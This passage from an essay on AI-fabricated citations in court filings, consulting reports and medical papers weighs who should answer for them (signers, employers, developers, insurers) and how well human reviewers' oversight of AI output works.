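The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and doesn't think the total is large.

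Charlotin lists cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list therefore misses fabrications that courts didn't notice or mention. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) adds that most American decisions come from state trial courts and never reach the databases that researchers search. If courts and opponents notice half of all fabrications, courts mention half of those in a decision, and half of those decisions are searchable, the list contains one in eight fabrications.

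Detection also depends on who the opponent is. In a Connecticut case on the list, the judge noted that the other side had no lawyer to point out the fake citations, so the court had to investigate them itself.

The count doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. It also doesn't measure how often lawyers catch fake cases, since the ones they delete before filing never appear on the list. A fall in the count could mean that AI systems invent fewer cases, that lawyers check more, or that the remaining errors are harder to notice. For example, a real case that doesn't support the argument can easily pass a quick search.

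Many of the people who file fabricated citations aren't professionals. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classes 64 of 100 British entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18 as involving lawyers. The collection includes suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee warns that it doesn't show which group makes more mistakes. But sanctions that threaten a lawyer's licence can't deter people who represent themselves.

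### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Firms also sign work. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the final instalment of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a government report on automated welfare penalties, according to the Associated Press's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* (2025). The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

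Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when Deloitte's report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

The recommendations in Deloitte's report may well be sound, but false references still harm readers, who can no longer tell which conclusions rest on real evidence. The barrister in the Ayinde case made a similar defence, that the legal principles were right even though the cases were fake, and the High Court said this missed the point. A partial refund to the client can't show that anyone examined the report before Deloitte delivered it.

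### What professional rules require

Professional guidance clearly makes lawyers responsible for checking AI output. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, told them in January 2024 not to take AI output on trust and to keep proper procedures for checking it. The High Court of Justice quoted this and similar guidance and concluded that publishing guidance wasn't enough.

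The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Some rules are more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules, under which filings must include verification that the authorities cited exist and that the citations are accurate. This makes explicit the lawyer's claim to have checked the citations, but it doesn't require her to say that she read the cases or that they support her argument.

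Britain's General Medical Council likewise holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI and expects them to work within their competence. Under International Standard on Auditing 230, auditors must also keep records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did and found, so a signature alone isn't enough. But in a June 2025 review, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, found that the six largest firms weren't formally monitoring how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

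### Being present and being able to find errors

A rule can require a person to approve AI work, or it can require an organisation to show that the person finds errors. An organisation can meet the first requirement by adding an approval button, but to meet the second it has to measure how well people check, for instance by planting errors or auditing work at random.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties go well beyond having someone present, but neither article sets a minimum rate at which overseers must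 catch errors or requires anyone to measure how many they catch.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that it already regulates, such as many medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, most tools for drafting legal briefs, program code or consulting reports will fall outside the high-risk category.

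Naito argues that Article 14 assumes reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve. If they are overloaded, the organisation may not notice, because it sees only the errors they catch. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 drafts a month, 5% of them wrong, and catch 80% of the errors. They catch 40 and miss 10. If the number of drafts doubles and the reviewers' catch rate falls to 40%, they still catch 40 but miss 60. Every draft would still be signed, and a manager who counts only caught errors would see no change.

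A legal minimum for the catch rate would be a problem because, as the model of checking time showed, a low catch rate can be reasonable when errors are rare or do little harm. A limit on the share of finished work with serious errors would be closer to what patients and clients care about. An organisation would need independent audits to show that it met the limit, and a small practice might not produce enough work of one kind to show this. Professional bodies could pool results from many small practices, but a careless practice might not be noticeable in the average.

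### The case for holding the signer responsible

Personal responsibility gives the signer a reason to check even when nobody is watching. How strong that reason is depends on the penalty and the chance that someone discovers the error. Suppose a lawyer can catch any fabricated case in a brief by spending an hour, worth $200 to her, checking every citation. If the AI system invents a case in 10% of briefs, someone discovers half of these, and the fine is $1,000, skipping the check costs her an average of $50 per brief. That is less than the $200 she saves, so the fine alone gives her too little reason to check.

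If getting caught would also damage her reputation and lose her $50,000 in future work, skipping the check costs her an average of $2,550, which makes the check worthwhile. But if a better system invents a case in only 0.5% of briefs, the average falls to about $128, and checking no longer pays. A conscientious lawyer would check anyway, but the threat of punishment gives lawyers less reason to check as AI becomes more reliable. Accuracy bonuses weaken in a similar way.

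There is little evidence on whether sanctions have made lawyers check more. In Canada, courts and tribunals flagged fictitious citations in seven decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025, and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026, according to an opinion article in National Magazine (2026). The article concludes that measures aimed at users haven't slowed the problem, but the number of cases might have grown even faster without them, since many more people were probably using AI. The recent fall in Charlotin's figures doesn't show whether sanctions worked either, because AI systems were improving at the same time.

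Individual responsibility also gives injured people someone to hold to account. Without it, a client might have to work out whether the lawyer, her firm or the company that made the AI system was at fault. But punishing a lawyer doesn't necessarily compensate her client. The New York lawyer who relied on three rounds of AI review lost his client the case by default, and the money he later had to pay covered another lawyer's fees and costs. The signer may also be unable to pay. Court News Ohio reports that the lawyer Ohio suspended owed more than $647,000 in court judgments.

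### Responsibility without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

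A reviewer can't check a report properly if her employer gives her two minutes for a check that takes twenty, withholds the evidence behind the report, or doesn't let her stop it. Punishing her doesn't give her the time, evidence or authority she lacks, and it may hide the cause of the failure. If the employer replaces her and keeps the same workload, the next reviewer will probably miss the same kind of error.

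Elish's argument is weaker for most fabricated citations. A lawyer can usually look up a case for free and can refuse to file a brief she hasn't read. Because cases are available for free, the High Court gave little weight to the barrister's lack of access to paid legal databases. It gave more weight to her inexperience and possible failures of supervision when it decided not to start contempt proceedings, and it asked the regulator to look into her training. Her chambers disputed her claim that she had received too little supervision.

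In the same case, a paralegal at the law centre nearly took blame she didn't deserve. She had sent the email about "cosmetic errors", so the first judge had reason to think that she had written it. Internal emails and notes later showed that the barrister had drafted it and the solicitor had approved it, and the High Court found the paralegal blameless. A record of who did what can therefore protect people as well as incriminate them, which a single name on a finished document can't do.

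Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argues that people often can't perform the oversight these policies require. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making an unreliable system look safe enough to use and shifting responsibility from the officials who chose it to the people who operate it. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it.

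This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system. Gathering evidence takes time, though, and an agency might keep a worse manual process while it waits. People who decide without AI also make mistakes, so a fair test would compare the proposed arrangement with the existing one. But Green's objection holds even if the AI system is better than people working alone. The agency should then justify the system by its measured performance, and should not cite a reviewer who rarely finds the system's errors as a safeguard.

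### Employers and developers

Employers choose the reviewers and decide how much time they get, so employers should share responsibility for shallow oversight. Under English law, a solicitor is already accountable for work that others do on her behalf, and the High Court said that in future cases it would ask whether managing partners and heads of chambers had met their responsibilities.

Shared responsibility can also lead each person to rely on the others. The law centre trusted the barrister to get the cases right, and she later asked the law centre to review her reply to the council. In a Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had violated professional rules but sanctioned only two. Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that the third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility.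 A firm can reduce the confusion by assigning each check to a particular lawyer. One might confirm that every case exists, and another that each case supports the argument.

The article in National Magazine argues that AI companies should share liability because their products produce the fake cases. A developer can correct a fault once for all its users, whereas thousands of lawyers would each have to catch it. But the developer doesn't know what a user will do with an answer, and the lawyer can look up the case. The argument for developer liability is stronger when a company sells its product as a reliable research tool. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised legal tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search legal databases before answering.

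Holding developers liable is also easier to justify when users have no practical way to check the output. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, will let people claim compensation for injuries that defective products cause. It could help a patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a client whose lawyer cited cases that an AI invented.

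### Insurance and independent audit

Insurance can pay the injured person even if the signer has no money. Catalini and colleagues expect this insurance to become its own business, with companies guaranteeing the results of AI work as well as producing them. They also want liability rules that make firms bear the rare, very large losses that unchecked AI could cause.

An insurer needs to know how well its customers check AI-generated work. Suppose an AI system gets 5% of drafts wrong and each error that escapes checking costs $1,000. A firm that catches 80% of the errors causes an average loss of $10 per draft, and one that catches 40% causes $30. If an insurer can't tell the two firms apart, it has to charge both about $20 per draft, so the careful firm subsidizes the careless one. Measuring their catch rates would let it charge each firm for its own risk, which would give the careless firm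 a reason to improve.

Independent audits could provide these measurements. They would also test whether anyone examined the work, which a promise to pay compensation can't do. But a firm that chooses and pays its own auditor may pick a lenient one, while an insurer that pays the claims has more reason to want an accurate audit.

Insurance has two other weaknesses. An insured signer loses less from an error and may check less, which is why policies usually leave part of each loss with the policyholder. If hundreds of firms use the same AI system, one fault could also cause claims from all of them at once. An insurer that treated their errors as unrelated would charge too little and might be unable to pay the claims.

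### Whether professionals should report AI errors

Most of these duties protect the client, the patient or the court in a particular case. A professional who corrects an error has done her duty in that case, even if the same AI system is making the same mistake elsewhere. If she doesn't report the error, every other professional who uses the system has to find it too.

Existing reporting rules mostly concern harm that has already happened. The first judge in the Ayinde case thought the barrister and the solicitors should have reported themselves to their regulators. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must tell the system's provider about serious incidents. But an error that a checker catches in time causes no incident, so regulators and providers learn much more about failed checks than about successful ones.

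A duty to report every error would leave professionals less time for checking. If a reviewer finds 30 errors a week and each report takes ten minutes, she would spend five hours of that week on reports. A narrower duty could cover errors that are likely to recur, could do serious harm and are hard for other users to notice. The programmer would have to report the double charge, because the repair passed its tests and other shops could easily adopt it. She wouldn't have to report a misspelled comment in the code.

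Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle in law and medicine, where even an anonymous description might identify a client or patient. Professionals may also fear that a report will be used against them. American aviation partly addresses these problems with a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A profession could similarly protect people who report AI errors they caught, without excusing those who file work they haven't read.

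The duty is strongest once other people rely on the mistake. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, in which researchers found 4,046 apparently fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Publishers had not responded in 98.4% of the affected papers. The references may not all come from AI, since paper mills also invent them. Either way, a doctor who looks one up to check the evidence for a treatment will find no such source. Review articles, on which clinical guidelines often rely, had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers.

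Correcting the record doesn't require deleting the mistake. A Tennessee judgment in Charlotin's database discusses citations that don't exist. Deleting them would have made the judge's reasoning hard to follow, so the editors kept the citations, removed the links and put a warning at the top.
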